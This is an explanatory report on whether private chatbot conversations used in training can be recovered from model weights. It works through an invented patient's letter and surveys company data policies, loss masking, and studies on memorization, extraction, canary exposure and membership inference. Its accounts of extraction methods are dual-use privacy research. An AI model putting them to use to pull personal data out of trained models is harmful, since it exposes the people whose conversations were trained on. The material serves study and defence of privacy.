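# Whether user conversations can be recovered from a trained model's weights, and the legal consequences

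## Where a conversation is kept and how it can reach a model's weights

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI run on such models, and all four companies use some user conversations to improve their models. Training sets a model's weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it outputs. Because language models can reproduce some of their training text, a private conversation used in training might later appear in a model's response to a stranger.

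This raises the technical question of whether anyone can recover the conversation from the weights, and the legal question of whether any law treats the weights as holding it, either as personal data, as a copy of a text or as a record that a court can demand. The answers can differ, since a statute may define personal data broadly enough to cover something that nobody has managed to read.

Suppose a user named Ruth Calder pastes a letter from a hospital clinic into a chatbot and asks what it means. The letter contains her name, phone number (020 7946 0018) and diagnosis of early kidney disease. The chatbot explains the diagnosis in plain words, addressing her by name but leaving out the number. This example is invented, but people do paste letters like this into chatbots.

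### The copies outside the weights

The company first saves the exact text of the conversation in a chat log, which it keeps in an ordinary database under Calder's account so that she can reopen it. An employee with the right permissions could look up the conversation, and the company can delete it like any other database entry.

The product's memory feature may also hold part of the letter. Such a feature saves short notes about a user or searches earlier chats, then adds this material to the model's input when the user asks something new. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), last updated on 13 October, and the accompanying privacy questions describe a Memory feature that draws on past chats, including sensitive details in them. To stop Gemini from drawing on a particular chat, a user has to delete it. ChatGPT has separate settings for memory and training, according to OpenAI's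 *Data controls in ChatGPT* as it stood on 4 November 2026, so Calder could switch off either one without the other.

People may also read the letter. At Google, human reviewers, some of them working for outside contractors, read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were poor or harmful, and suggest better ones. According to a help page current on 2 December 2026, OpenAI lets a limited number of staff and contractors see user content for several purposes, including improving its models unless the user has opted out of that. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots told *Business Insider* they had seen real names, phone numbers and email addresses. They also said that unredacted personal data turned up more often on Meta's projects than on similar work for other companies. Calder's letter is the kind of material they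 described, though four people are a small sample and speak only for the projects they worked on.

Finally, engineers may copy the conversation into a training dataset, a filtered collection of examples stored apart from the logs. This copy can remain after the original is deleted. Under Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, as of July 2026, the company may keep de-identified chats in its training pipelines for up to five years if the user has agreed to training.

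All of these copies are readable text. The weights are different, and it takes some account of training to see how.

### How training changes the weights

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model then works through the text, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that really does come next and computes a penalty, called the loss:

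L = −ln p(next token | all the tokens before it)

Take the opening of Calder's letter, "Dear Ms Calder". If the model gives "Calder" a probability of one in a thousand after "Dear Ms", the loss at that position is about 6.9. If it gives one in two, the loss is about 0.7. For each weight w, the training software works out how a small change would alter the loss, and then moves the weight a little way in the direction that lowers it:

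w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. In practice each step averages over many texts, so one letter changes any single weight very slightly. Together, the steps mostly teach the model general patterns, such as that clinic letters open with a greeting or that London phone numbers start with 020. However, the procedure doesn't separate a useful pattern from a particular person's number, because learning either one lowers the loss.

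Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, they run this procedure over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and then using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or another program scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

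It is hard to establish from outside where Calder's conversation would enter this sequence. As of July 2026, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three main sources for its models: public web content, material from partners and information from users. It adds that different stages may use different types of information. A chat could serve as an example to imitate, or only as a prompt for the model to practise on. Google uses its reviewers' suggested answers to help its models respond better, and a user's question paired with an improved answer is a natural post-training example. OpenAI may also use information and its own models to generate synthetic prompts, so a rewritten version of a conversation could enter training instead of the original. The route matters to Calder because her phone number appears only in her own message, and a developer can use loss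 masking, which leaves the user's side of a conversation out of what the model is trained to predict.

### Memorization, and things that look like it

Researchers say a model has memorized a training text if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model's weights. A future model would have memorized Calder's letter if someone could reconstruct most of it this way, even if nobody ever asked for it. Extraction is deliberately getting a model to output memorized training text. Regurgitation is the output of such text whether or not anyone sought it, such as when another patient asks for a sample clinic letter and receives Calder's.

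The absence of a stored copy does not settle whether someone could rebuild the text of a conversation from a model's weights. OpenAI states that its models do not store or retain copies of their training data, and compares ChatGPT to a teacher who can explain a subject without reciting the textbook. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, as of August 2026, says more narrowly that models do not store text "like a database". Both statements describe the file format correctly. A file of weights has no entry for Calder that an engineer could open, and a running model does not consult the dataset. But both companies also take precautions that would be pointless if the weights never allowed anyone to rebuild training text. OpenAI removes duplicate content from its training data "to reduce the risk of repeating training data", and Anthropic, on a page about privacy requests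 current in July 2026, mentions techniques that make Claude less likely to reproduce training data.

People can also mistake a product's other features for memorization. If Calder returns a week later and the chatbot asks about her kidneys, the software's memory feature probably found a note or an old chat and added it to the model's input. Chatbots that search the web or read a user's email add text in the same way. In each case the text comes from a database, the weights may contain no trace of it, and the product can no longer fetch it once the company deletes the entry. A name in an answer is therefore weak evidence about the weights until someone has ruled out these sources, the current conversation, and a lucky guess.

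### What the companies do with chats today

Whether Calder's letter is used for training depends first on her account type and settings. OpenAI trains by default on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, but users can switch this off. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, a policy that took effect on 8 October 2025 allowed the company to train on chats from its Free, Pro and Max plans if users permit it. Wheeler (2025) was more critical in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describing the change as a move from opt-in consent to training on chats unless users disable a setting. The policy's latest revision, of 8 July 2026, still lets users choose.

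Google may use saved Gemini chats to train its models while the user's Keep activity setting is on. When the setting is off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and does not train on them unless the user sends feedback. Google also creates anonymised data from chats to improve its services, and the user's Gemini settings do not control this.

Meta gives users less choice. It says on an undated help page that it uses people's interactions with its AIs to improve those AIs. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reported in a note dated 28 December 2025 that Facebook had revised its privacy policy to cover prompts, responses and feedback, as well as what other people tell Meta's AI about a user. The policy would therefore cover Calder even if her sister had pasted the letter. The last clear account of opting out is older. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts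 on user data* (2024) found that Meta allowed it only in Brazil and Europe.

In Europe, neither OpenAI nor Google generally asks for consent to train on text chats. OpenAI relies on "legitimate interests", according to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026, version of 4 June). This ground in European data protection law lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the person. Google relies on the same ground to improve its models with chats, and on consent to use audio recordings.

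Opting out has exceptions that a user could easily trigger by accident. If Calder clicks the thumbs-up button under the explanation of her diagnosis, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as of August 2026, permits training on the entire conversation even though she has opted out. Google treats feedback similarly and collects up to the last 24 hours of chats with it. Under Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, as of December 2025, the company may also train on feedback and on conversations that its safety systems flag. The same page excludes the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive, but includes anything a user copies into the chat. If Calder had let Claude read the letter from her Drive instead of pasting it, the raw file would have stayed out of training.

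Business customers get different terms. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its business, enterprise, education and healthcare workspaces, or from the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Google promises that, without permission, no human will review content from Workspace, its suite for organisations, and that it will not use that content for training outside the customer's own domain. Anthropic's 2025 change applied only to consumer plans. Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with some exceptions, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* Meta, however, says it may improve its AI using the messages that customers exchange with shops and companies that answer them using Meta's AI. So by default, OpenAI could train on Calder's letter if she pasted it into her own ChatGPT account, but not if a hospital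 sent it through the API.

### Removing names, and deleting a chat after training

All four companies describe some removal of identifiers, which can mean two different operations. The first cuts the link between a chat and an account. Anthropic detaches chats from the user's ID before using them, and Google disconnects them from the account before sending them to outside reviewers. For Calder, this removes her login email from the record but leaves "Dear Ms Calder" and the phone number in the body of the letter. The second operation searches the text itself. Anthropic uses tools to "filter or obfuscate" sensitive data, OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training datasets, and Meta says it may de-identify and aggregate some data when preparing it. None of these statements includes the figure that would matter here, which is how many names or numbers get through.

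Anthropic says it does not link personal data in its training material to particular individuals, and that this limits its ability to find one person's information on request.

Suppose Calder then deletes the conversation. At OpenAI, it disappears from her account at once and from the company's systems within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* as of November 2026, unless the company must keep it for legal or security reasons or has already de-identified it and separated it from her account. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (version of 18 May 2026), this last exception covers content that users have allowed the company to use for improving its models. A copy in a training dataset can therefore remain after the log is deleted. Google deletes saved chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period or deletes them sooner. If a reviewer has seen a chat,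 Google keeps it for up to three years regardless of the user's choice. In 2024, Meta promised not to use deleted chats for *future* training, Axios reported.

Anthropic is the clearest about what happens to data in models that already exist. If a user deletes a chat, Anthropic will not train future models on it, but the data stays in training runs already under way and in models already trained. The same is true when a user turns off the training setting, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, as of August 2026. Turning it off also excludes stored chats from later training runs, whereas OpenAI promises only that it will not train on new conversations after a user opts out.

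If a model has memorized Calder's phone number, deleting the log doesn't remove the number from the weights. Deletion can even make the memorization harder to detect, because someone checking a suspicious output would compare it with the log and the training dataset. If both were gone and the model produced her letter word for word, anyone but Calder would find it difficult to tell whether the model had memorized the letter or invented a plausible one.

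## Which parts of a conversation training teaches a model to reproduce

A model is most likely to reproduce a phone number from a user's message if the developer trains it to predict every word of the chat. The risk is lower if the developer trains it to predict only the chatbot's replies, or uses the chat only as a prompt for the model to practice answering.

### The loss on each side of a conversation

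Suppose the chatbot's reply begins: "Ms Calder, this letter says you have early kidney disease, which means that your kidneys filter your blood a little less well than they should." Let u₁, u₂ and so on stand for the tokens of Calder's message, including the letter, and a₁, a₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply. If the developer trains on the whole chat, the loss adds up a penalty for every token on both sides:

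L(whole chat) = −Σ ln p(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁) − Σ ln p(aⱼ | u, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁)

With loss masking, the developer drops the first sum:

L(masked) = −Σ ln p(aⱼ | u, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁)

The letter still appears in the second formula, to the right of the bar. The model receives it as input while predicting the reply, but training does not penalize the model for failing to predict the letter itself.

| Text | Where it appears | Must the model predict it without a mask? | And with a mask? |
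|---|---|---|---|
| "Calder" | Letter and reply | Yes, in both places | Only in the reply |
| 020 7946 0018 | Letter | Yes | No |
| "early kidney disease" | Letter and reply | Yes, in both places | Only in the reply |
| "filter your blood" | Reply | Yes | Yes |

If the model can only guess the last eight digits of the phone number, it gives each correct digit a probability of about one in ten, which is a loss of about 2.3 per digit. Training on the whole chat adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, which is possible only by learning the number. If a mask excludes those digits from the loss, training doesn't push the model to learn them.

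Developers have reasons other than privacy to mask users' questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that computing the loss on these questions wastes training effort on text the assistant never has to write, and can lead the model to memorize them. But a masked letter is still part of training. *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a 2026 OpenAI study by Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, points out that the input still affects the model's predictions and therefore how the weights change.

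### Training on both sides

Pre-training normally has no mask, so a model would learn directly from the phone number in a chat log. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar experiment, in which researchers added invented secrets to the ends of conversations and put each conversation into a model's pre-training data 1, 4 or 16 times. Secrets made of very rare tokens leaked the most, while other kinds leaked significantly only when the conversation appeared 16 times. A phone number consists of common digits, which suggests that a single copy of Calder's letter would carry a fairly low risk of leaking it.

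Training a model on both prompts and responses can also let someone recover a prompt from its response. Ordinary language models write from left to right, so they have no direct way to fill in a message that came before a known answer. Diffusion language models, a newer design, fill gaps in a text in any order, using the words before and after each gap. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, trained two of these models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on 10,000 pairs of prompts and responses, with the loss covering both. Given only the responses, LLaDA reproduced the prompt word for word in 3.36% of cases and Dream in 1.78%. In the usual direction, from prompt to response, the rates were 10.32% and 10.62%.

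These rates are hard to apply to Calder's letter because the models went through the training data five times, the tests used only prompts and responses of up to 100 tokens, and some short questions are easy to guess from their answers. But the experiment shows that someone who had only the chatbot's explanation of Calder's diagnosis could try to recover the letter from it, a risk that left-to-right tests would miss.

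### Task bots, and facts that change form

It is tempting to conclude that a model cannot memorize text that serves only as context. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, draw this conclusion about chatbots that book restaurants, hotels and trains. They built one by training Llama 2 7B on MultiWOZ, a public collection of 8,438 such dialogues. At each turn the bot writes a structured summary of what the user has asked for so far, such as "Train (day=Friday, people=2)". Software uses the summary to search a database, and the bot then chooses an action and writes a reply. The loss has one term for each thing the bot writes:

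L = −ln p(S | H) − ln p(A | H, S, D) − ln p(R | H, S, D, A)

Here H is the conversation so far, S the summary, D the database results, A the action and R the reply. The user's words are in H, which appears only to the right of the bar. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model does not memorize H and that nobody can extract it directly.

They extracted the summaries instead. First they gave the bot no information about any user, collected 10,000 outputs, removed repeats and kept the 100 that looked most like training data. At best, 26% of the full summaries matched the training data when they picked the 100 with a standard measure of the model's confidence, and 42% when they used their own measure. They then gave the bot part of a real summary from the training data and had it complete the rest. In the best case, over 70% of the full summaries and all of the individual values, such as names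 and times, were correct.

The figures overstate the danger to any one user. A summary counted as a match if it was identical to, or part of, any summary in the training data, and the 26% consisted of summaries with only about two facts each. Many users could share a summary that short, such as a request for a train for two on a Friday. An attacker would already have to know part of someone's request to get the 70%. The training data also repeated facts heavily, because a price range mentioned in the first of ten turns normally stays in the summary for the other nine.

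Even so, masking the user's turn does not protect a secret that appears in the assistant's turn. If a clinic's bot summarised Calder's letter as "Patient (name=Calder, phone=020 7946 0018)", the model would be trained to write her number, although the loss ignored her own message. The same holds when the answer is itself the sensitive fact. In one test in *TRAP* (2026), researchers trained a model to produce a patient's diagnosis from the case and identifier, with the loss on the diagnosis alone.

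### Does repeating the user's words matter?

Zhang and colleagues derive their claim about the user's own words from the loss formula, without trying to extract those words. One objection is that replies often repeat what the user wrote. For example, Calder's name is in the chatbot's reply, so the model is trained to predict it even when the user's words are masked.

Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the closest test of this objection. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to classify bank customers' queries, and added 64 invented customers, each with a four-digit code that the model had to include in its answer. The customer's message showed the code in one version of the training data, while in the other it was replaced with "[redacted]" and appeared only in the answer. After training, the researchers hid the code in the message and ranked the true code among all 10,000 possible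 codes by the probability the model gave each one.

When the message had shown the code, the true code typically ranked no better than about 4,350th, even after appearing 64 times in training. Chance would put it around 5,000th. When the message had hidden the code, the true code typically ranked first after only 16 appearances. A similar experiment with codes in screenshots gave the same pattern.

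The loss explains the difference. A capable model can already copy "Calder" from the letter into the reply. If it gives her name a probability of 0.95 there, the loss at that position is only 0.05, so storing the name in the weights would barely lower it. When the code is hidden, the model can lower its loss only by learning which code belongs to which customer. Schwarzschild and colleagues put a different code in the message, and the first model repeated the new code every time, which confirmed that it was copying.

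So a reply that repeats the user's words may add little risk, while one that reworks them could add more. When the message contained the code in disguise, such as a list of fruits standing for digits, memorization was generally between the two extremes.

Removing a name from only part of a conversation before training could therefore be worse than not removing it at all. Suppose a filter deletes "Calder" from the letter but misses it in the reply. The model can no longer copy the name and has to learn it from the rest of the letter, as it did with the redacted codes. The same could happen if the chatbot took a fact from its memory feature and the training example left out the memory note. Both cases are extrapolated from results with invented codes, and Schwarzschild and colleagues warn against treating their low figures as a privacy guarantee, since other prompts might recover more.

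Their experiment also doesn't cover Calder's phone number, which is in her message but not in the reply. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested a closer case in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They trained models on German hospital records for tasks whose desired answers contained no personal details, then gave the models the text leading up to a patient's name, plus the name's first letter. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, completed names correctly 91 times, up from 25 before this training, but the number of different names it got right stayed at 15. For the larger Llama 3.1 8B, correct completions fell from 83 to 48. Names in document headers appeared in the output only when the researchers trained with steps about ten times as large.

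*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests two models on two sets of maths problems and compares training with and without a mask, which Szep and colleagues did not do. In every combination, masking the questions, so that the loss is computed on the answers alone, reduced near-verbatim extraction of those questions. It did not remove the risk in tests where an attacker had tampered with the training data, though ordinary training may leave less to extract. On this evidence, a mask makes the model much less likely to reproduce Calder's phone number, but it is too strong to say the number was "not memorized".

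### What a match in meaning proves

Developers seldom publish their post-training data, so outsiders usually have nothing to compare a model's output with. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMo 2, whose developers did release the data, including 939,000 supervised examples. The researchers gave OLMo 2 13B only the markers that come before a user's message, so the model made up both a question and an answer, and they did this a million times. An embedding model then converted every output and training example into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The researchers counted an output as memorized if its similarity to some training example reached 0.95, a threshold they chose by hand after looking at examples.

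Comparing the model's outputs with its post-training data by meaning reveals far more memorization than comparing them by characters. Under two standard string-matching scores, almost none of 100,000 outputs counted as memorized at the usual threshold of 0.9. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching undercounts memorization by at least a factor of ten. In one example, the model produced a multiple-choice question with the same equation as a training question but different wrong options. The two questions scored 0.986 for similarity of meaning but only 0.699 for similarity of characters.

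Whether the model "memorized" that question depends on what one wants to protect. Barbero and colleagues were interested in the commercial value of training data, for which the wrong options hardly matter. They trained a smaller model on about 930,000 examples generated this way, and it did about as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the real data. Memorized text could also pass from one model to another if a developer trains a new model on an old one's output.

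String matching penalises differences in the details that matter to Calder. A model might produce a clinic letter with her diagnosis but someone else's name and number. That letter could score above 0.95 for similarity to hers and reveal nothing about her. A loose paraphrase stating that Ruth Calder has early kidney disease would expose her without sharing a full sentence with the original. A match in meaning is good evidence that training examples of that kind shaped the output, but to show that the output contains one person's information, someone has to check the name, the number and the connection between them.

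The result also leaves open which stage of training was responsible. The model was much more likely to reproduce examples if similar ones had appeared in the earlier training data, so the supervised stage may only have reinforced them. The method requires control over the markers around a user's message, which users of closed services such as ChatGPT don't normally have.

### Preference data and reinforcement learning

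If Calder clicks the thumbs-up button or picks the better of two replies, the developer can use her choice as preference data. One common method is to train a reward model, a separate model that scores replies, and use its scores to guide the assistant's reinforcement learning. Another is to train the assistant directly to make the preferred reply more likely than the rejected one.

*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) found much more memorization when models were trained directly on preferences between pieces of code than when the same examples were used only to train a reward model. With direct training, Google's Gemma 2B model memorized 18.2% of one set of examples and the 7B model 19.5%. When those examples went only into a reward model, the assistant memorized 0.9%. On a second set, the figures were 0.6% for direct training and zero through the reward model. The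 gap is probably because a reward model gives the assistant scores rather than text, although the reward model's own weights might still hold some of the examples.

Reinforcement learning seems to offer even less opportunity to memorize a user's message. The developer adjusts the weights to raise the average reward:

J = average of r(x, y), with each reply y drawn from p(y | x)

The user's message x is again an input that the model conditions on, so training does not reward the model for predicting it. Early evidence was consistent with this. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a 2025 survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, reported minimal evidence that models memorize data from the reward-model or reinforcement-learning stages, although text memorized in earlier fine-tuning usually remained memorized after them. The survey also noted that few researchers had studied memorization in these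 stages.

Barbero and colleagues then found a counterexample in Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7B model that its developers had trained by reinforcement learning on a public set of mostly mathematical questions. Among 100,000 outputs, they found several training questions reproduced word for word. Many training questions were also more probable after reinforcement learning than before, in some cases rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. They could not explain the mechanism.

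That comparison covered only questions from the training set, so part of the rise may come from the model learning their style. Style is a weaker explanation for the word-for-word copies, though some of those questions might also have been in the pre-training data. The finding means that a company can't rule out memorization of Calder's chat just by saying that it used the chat as a prompt for reinforcement learning.

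### Learning from what the user says next

Some newer methods learn from the user's reaction. Suppose Calder writes back: "Call me Ruth, please. And what about my diabetes?" Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use a message like this to grade the reply that came before it. They have the model recompute the probability of each token in its reply, this time with the follow-up message o in view, and compare the result with the original probability:

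score(aⱼ) = ln p(aⱼ | u, o, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁) − ln p(aⱼ | u, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁)

If adding Calder's request to the model's input lowers the probability of "Ms" from 0.6 to 0.05, the score for "Ms" is about −2.5, and training makes "Ms" less likely in such replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues applied the method to 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with OpenAI's models. One of the models they trained, Qwen3-8B, improved on every benchmark they used.

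The follow-up message is only context here too, and in the version run on these logged chats, only tokens from the actual reply are scored. The word "diabetes" is not in the reply, so the model does not directly learn to write it. The full form of the method is riskier because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens and trains the model to answer without the follow-up as it would have answered with it. "Diabetes" could then become more likely after a letter that never mentions it, much as the bank model learned codes that it could not see. The benchmarks measured how well the models followed instructions, wrote, solved problems and recalled facts, so they don't show how often this would happen with real users' details.

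## How memorization is defined and measured

Researchers measure memorization in several ways, which differ mainly in what the tester must already have. Calder could give a model the first half of her letter and see whether it writes the second half. Someone who has never seen the letter can't run that test, and might not recognise the letter if the model produced it.

### Completing a text from its beginning

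The most common test splits a training text in two. The tester gives the model the first part as a cue and checks whether it continues with exactly the second part. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string s extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains s directly after some k-token cue c, and

f(c) = s

Here f(c) is the model's output under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Researchers now usually call extraction under this definition "discoverable extraction". Suppose Calder's letter contains the words "We will ring you on 020 7946 0018". If the model completes "We will ring you on" with her number, the number is extractable with that cue.

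Many studies require a match of 50 tokens, or about 25 words. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, chose this length after comparing news articles with training data compiled before the articles were written. Apart from quotations, they found no shared passage longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe. A 50-token match is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence. But a phone number is much shorter, so a study using this threshold would not count it as memorization if a model produced Calder's number but got the surrounding words wrong.

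Models can complete some passages they have never seen. Carlini and colleagues gave their cues to GPT-2, which had trained on a different dataset, and it completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases. GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size that had trained on the passages, completed 40%, and the difference between the two rates is the evidence of memorization.

The test also treats a near miss as a complete failure. *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (Chen and Shokri, 2026) instead counts k, the number of tokens in an n-token continuation that the model does not rank first. If the model ranks every digit of Calder's number first except one, k is 1, and someone who could correct that digit would have the whole number. By this measure, about 90% of the training sequences studied were partly memorized. That figure probably overstates memorization,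 because a model trained on English also ranks many tokens first in sentences it has not been trained on.

Calder and a developer that still has the training data can both run a completion test. A stranger would have to guess the cue, and even if "Dear Ms Calder" were right, many different letters could follow it.

### Extraction without the training data

Nasr and colleagues call a training text *extractably* memorized if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model output it. This definition is closer to the risk Calder faces from strangers.

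The researchers compared the two definitions on GPT-Neo 6B, using about 16,600 training sequences. Given the true beginning of each sequence, the model completed 5,010 of them. The researchers then prompted the model with short snippets of Wikipedia and generated several hundred billion tokens. This output contained 1,799 of the 5,010, just over a third, along with 618 sequences that the completion test had missed, probably because that test relied on greedy decoding. So each test misses some text in the weights that the other finds.

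The researchers could count these matches because GPT-Neo's training data is public, unlike the conversations that companies train on.

### How many attempts it takes

Chatbots usually don't pick the most probable token every time. They draw the next token at random, favouring the probable ones, so the same request can produce different answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore measure q, the chance that a single attempt produces the whole text s after its cue c. For a 50-token text:

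q = p(s₁ | c) × p(s₂ | c, s₁) × … × p(s₅₀ | c, s₁ … s₄₉)

The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance P of getting the text at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Solving for the number of attempts needed gives n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − q). The table applies this formula to a 50-token passage in which every token has the same probability.

| Probability of each token | Chance per attempt (q) | Attempts for a 95% chance |
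|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 580 |
| 0.8 | 0.00001 | 210,000 |
| 0.5 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3,400,000,000,000,000 |

Because the probabilities multiply, a modest drop at each token greatly reduces the probability of generating the whole passage. If each token has a probability of 0.9, someone could recover the passage in an afternoon, but at 0.5 it would take more than 100,000 years at a thousand attempts a second.

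These figures assume random draws. If the right token has a probability of 0.9 at every position, greedy decoding produces the passage at the first attempt, since no other token can be more probable. Random draws help when the right token is not the most probable one at some position, because greedy decoding then picks a different token. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, Pythia 12B, an open model, ranked the right token first 36 times in a row and then second. Greedy decoding left the training text there and never returned to it, but a random draw had a 16.2% chance of producing all 50 tokens.

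Hayes and colleagues also tested 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a public collection in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding recovered 3.07% of them from Pythia 12B, while 16.07% were recoverable with enough random attempts. But the greedy decoding rate can overstate the risk when someone makes only a few random attempts. On the smaller Pythia 2.8B, it took more than 17 random attempts per passage before as many passages had an even chance of appearing as greedy decoding recovered.

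A model might produce almost any text if people try often enough, even text it hasn't memorized. Hayes and colleagues tested for this using emails that Pythia 2.8B had not trained on. Given 500,000 attempts per email, 0.3% of these emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. The unseen emails came from a different collection, so they may have been harder to guess for other reasons, but a gap that wide is difficult to explain without memorization.

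No natural threshold exists for how high q must be for text to count as memorized, and *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) treats the threshold as a choice researchers must make. The measure also covers only the reproduction of exact wording, which *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) distinguishes from disclosure about a person.

Someone who has the passage can calculate q by running the model over it once, but anyone else can only make attempts and read the results. At q = 0.005, 580 attempts would produce about three copies of the passage and 577 other texts, with no way to tell which are which from the text alone. Hayes and colleagues point out that people can check some secrets by other means, such as calling a phone number. Calder's diagnosis would be much harder to check.

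### Planted secrets

A developer can avoid the problem of recognising a secret by planting one. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced this method for language models, and Schwarzschild and colleagues used it with their invented customers' codes. The planted string is called a canary, and its rank among all the strings that the developer could have planted gives its exposure:

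exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the canary)

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so the maximum exposure is about 30, reached when the model assigns the planted number a higher probability than any other. If the planted number ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 20. Each extra point halves the number of guesses someone would need if they tried the candidates from most to least probable according to the model.

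Exposure measures how a secret ranks against other candidates, not the chance that the model will output it. Carlini and colleagues planted "The random number is 281265017" in a small model's training data, and that number ranked first out of a billion candidates. Yet the model's most probable next digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding would have started with the wrong digit.

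Their largest test is unusually close to Calder's situation because it used Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email and was trained on the private emails of millions of users. The researchers planted random word sequences between 1 and 10,000 times among about a billion others. Sequences planted once showed negligible exposure, and even those planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, far too low for the researchers to extract. This is reassuring about one-off messages, but Smart Compose was an older type of model with only millions of weights, far fewer than today's chatbots have.

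More recent results make it harder to generalize from any one canary test. In experiments with codes hidden from the model's input, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a canary's exposure depends on which other canaries are present. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, codes that appeared only once typically ranked around 1,160th among 20,000 candidates. When they added other canaries that appeared 8 and 16 times, the same codes typically ranked around 160th.

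Exposure also depended on when the model saw a canary. When gpt-oss-20b was trained with a constant step size, canaries it saw near the end had much higher exposure than those it saw early. When the step size shrank during training, as is common practice, the early canaries had higher exposure. A developer's report of low exposure therefore applies only to its canaries under one training schedule. Calder's letter may have appeared at a different point in training, alongside different data.

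Calder could also have someone rank her own phone number against alternatives, without planting anything. A stranger who doesn't know the number would learn little from the ranking, because some number always comes first, even if the model was never trained on hers.

### Was this text in the training data?

In membership inference, a narrower test, someone who has a record and access to a model tries to determine whether the record was in the model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) defined it this way.

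The simplest method is to check whether the model's loss on the text is low. But a clinic letter full of standard phrases has a low loss anyway, so stronger methods compare the model with a reference model that did not train on the text:

score(x) = ln p(x | model) − ln p(x | reference model)

Researchers often summarise the results as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

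Even tests that use a great deal of compute do poorly on text that a model has seen once. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with up to a billion weights to compare each target with 128 reference models. For models trained for one pass over a typical amount of data, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. They also found no correlation between how easily they could identify a text as training data and how easily they could extract it.

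Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a cleaner experiment on OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its pre-training, swapping in one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The institute's original model served as a nearly perfect reference because it had trained without those documents but on otherwise the same data in the same order.

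For documents inserted once, the AUC was 0.767. But with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of documents not in the training data, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. Suppose an investigator tests 10,000 letters, of which 100 were in the training data. The test would flag about 4 of those 100 and 99 of the others, so a flagged letter would probably be a false alarm. A refined score with separate thresholds for each type of document caught 31.4%, but most of the flagged letters would still be false alarms. Without a reference model, the results were close to guessing.

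The evidence is much stronger for collections of documents. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that a model had trained on the group, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. A company whose staff had pasted dozens of documents into a chatbot might have a better case than Calder, who had one letter. But the company would need similar documents that it knew were not in the training data, and a reference model close to the chatbot's own, which outsiders could hardly build for a commercial chatbot.

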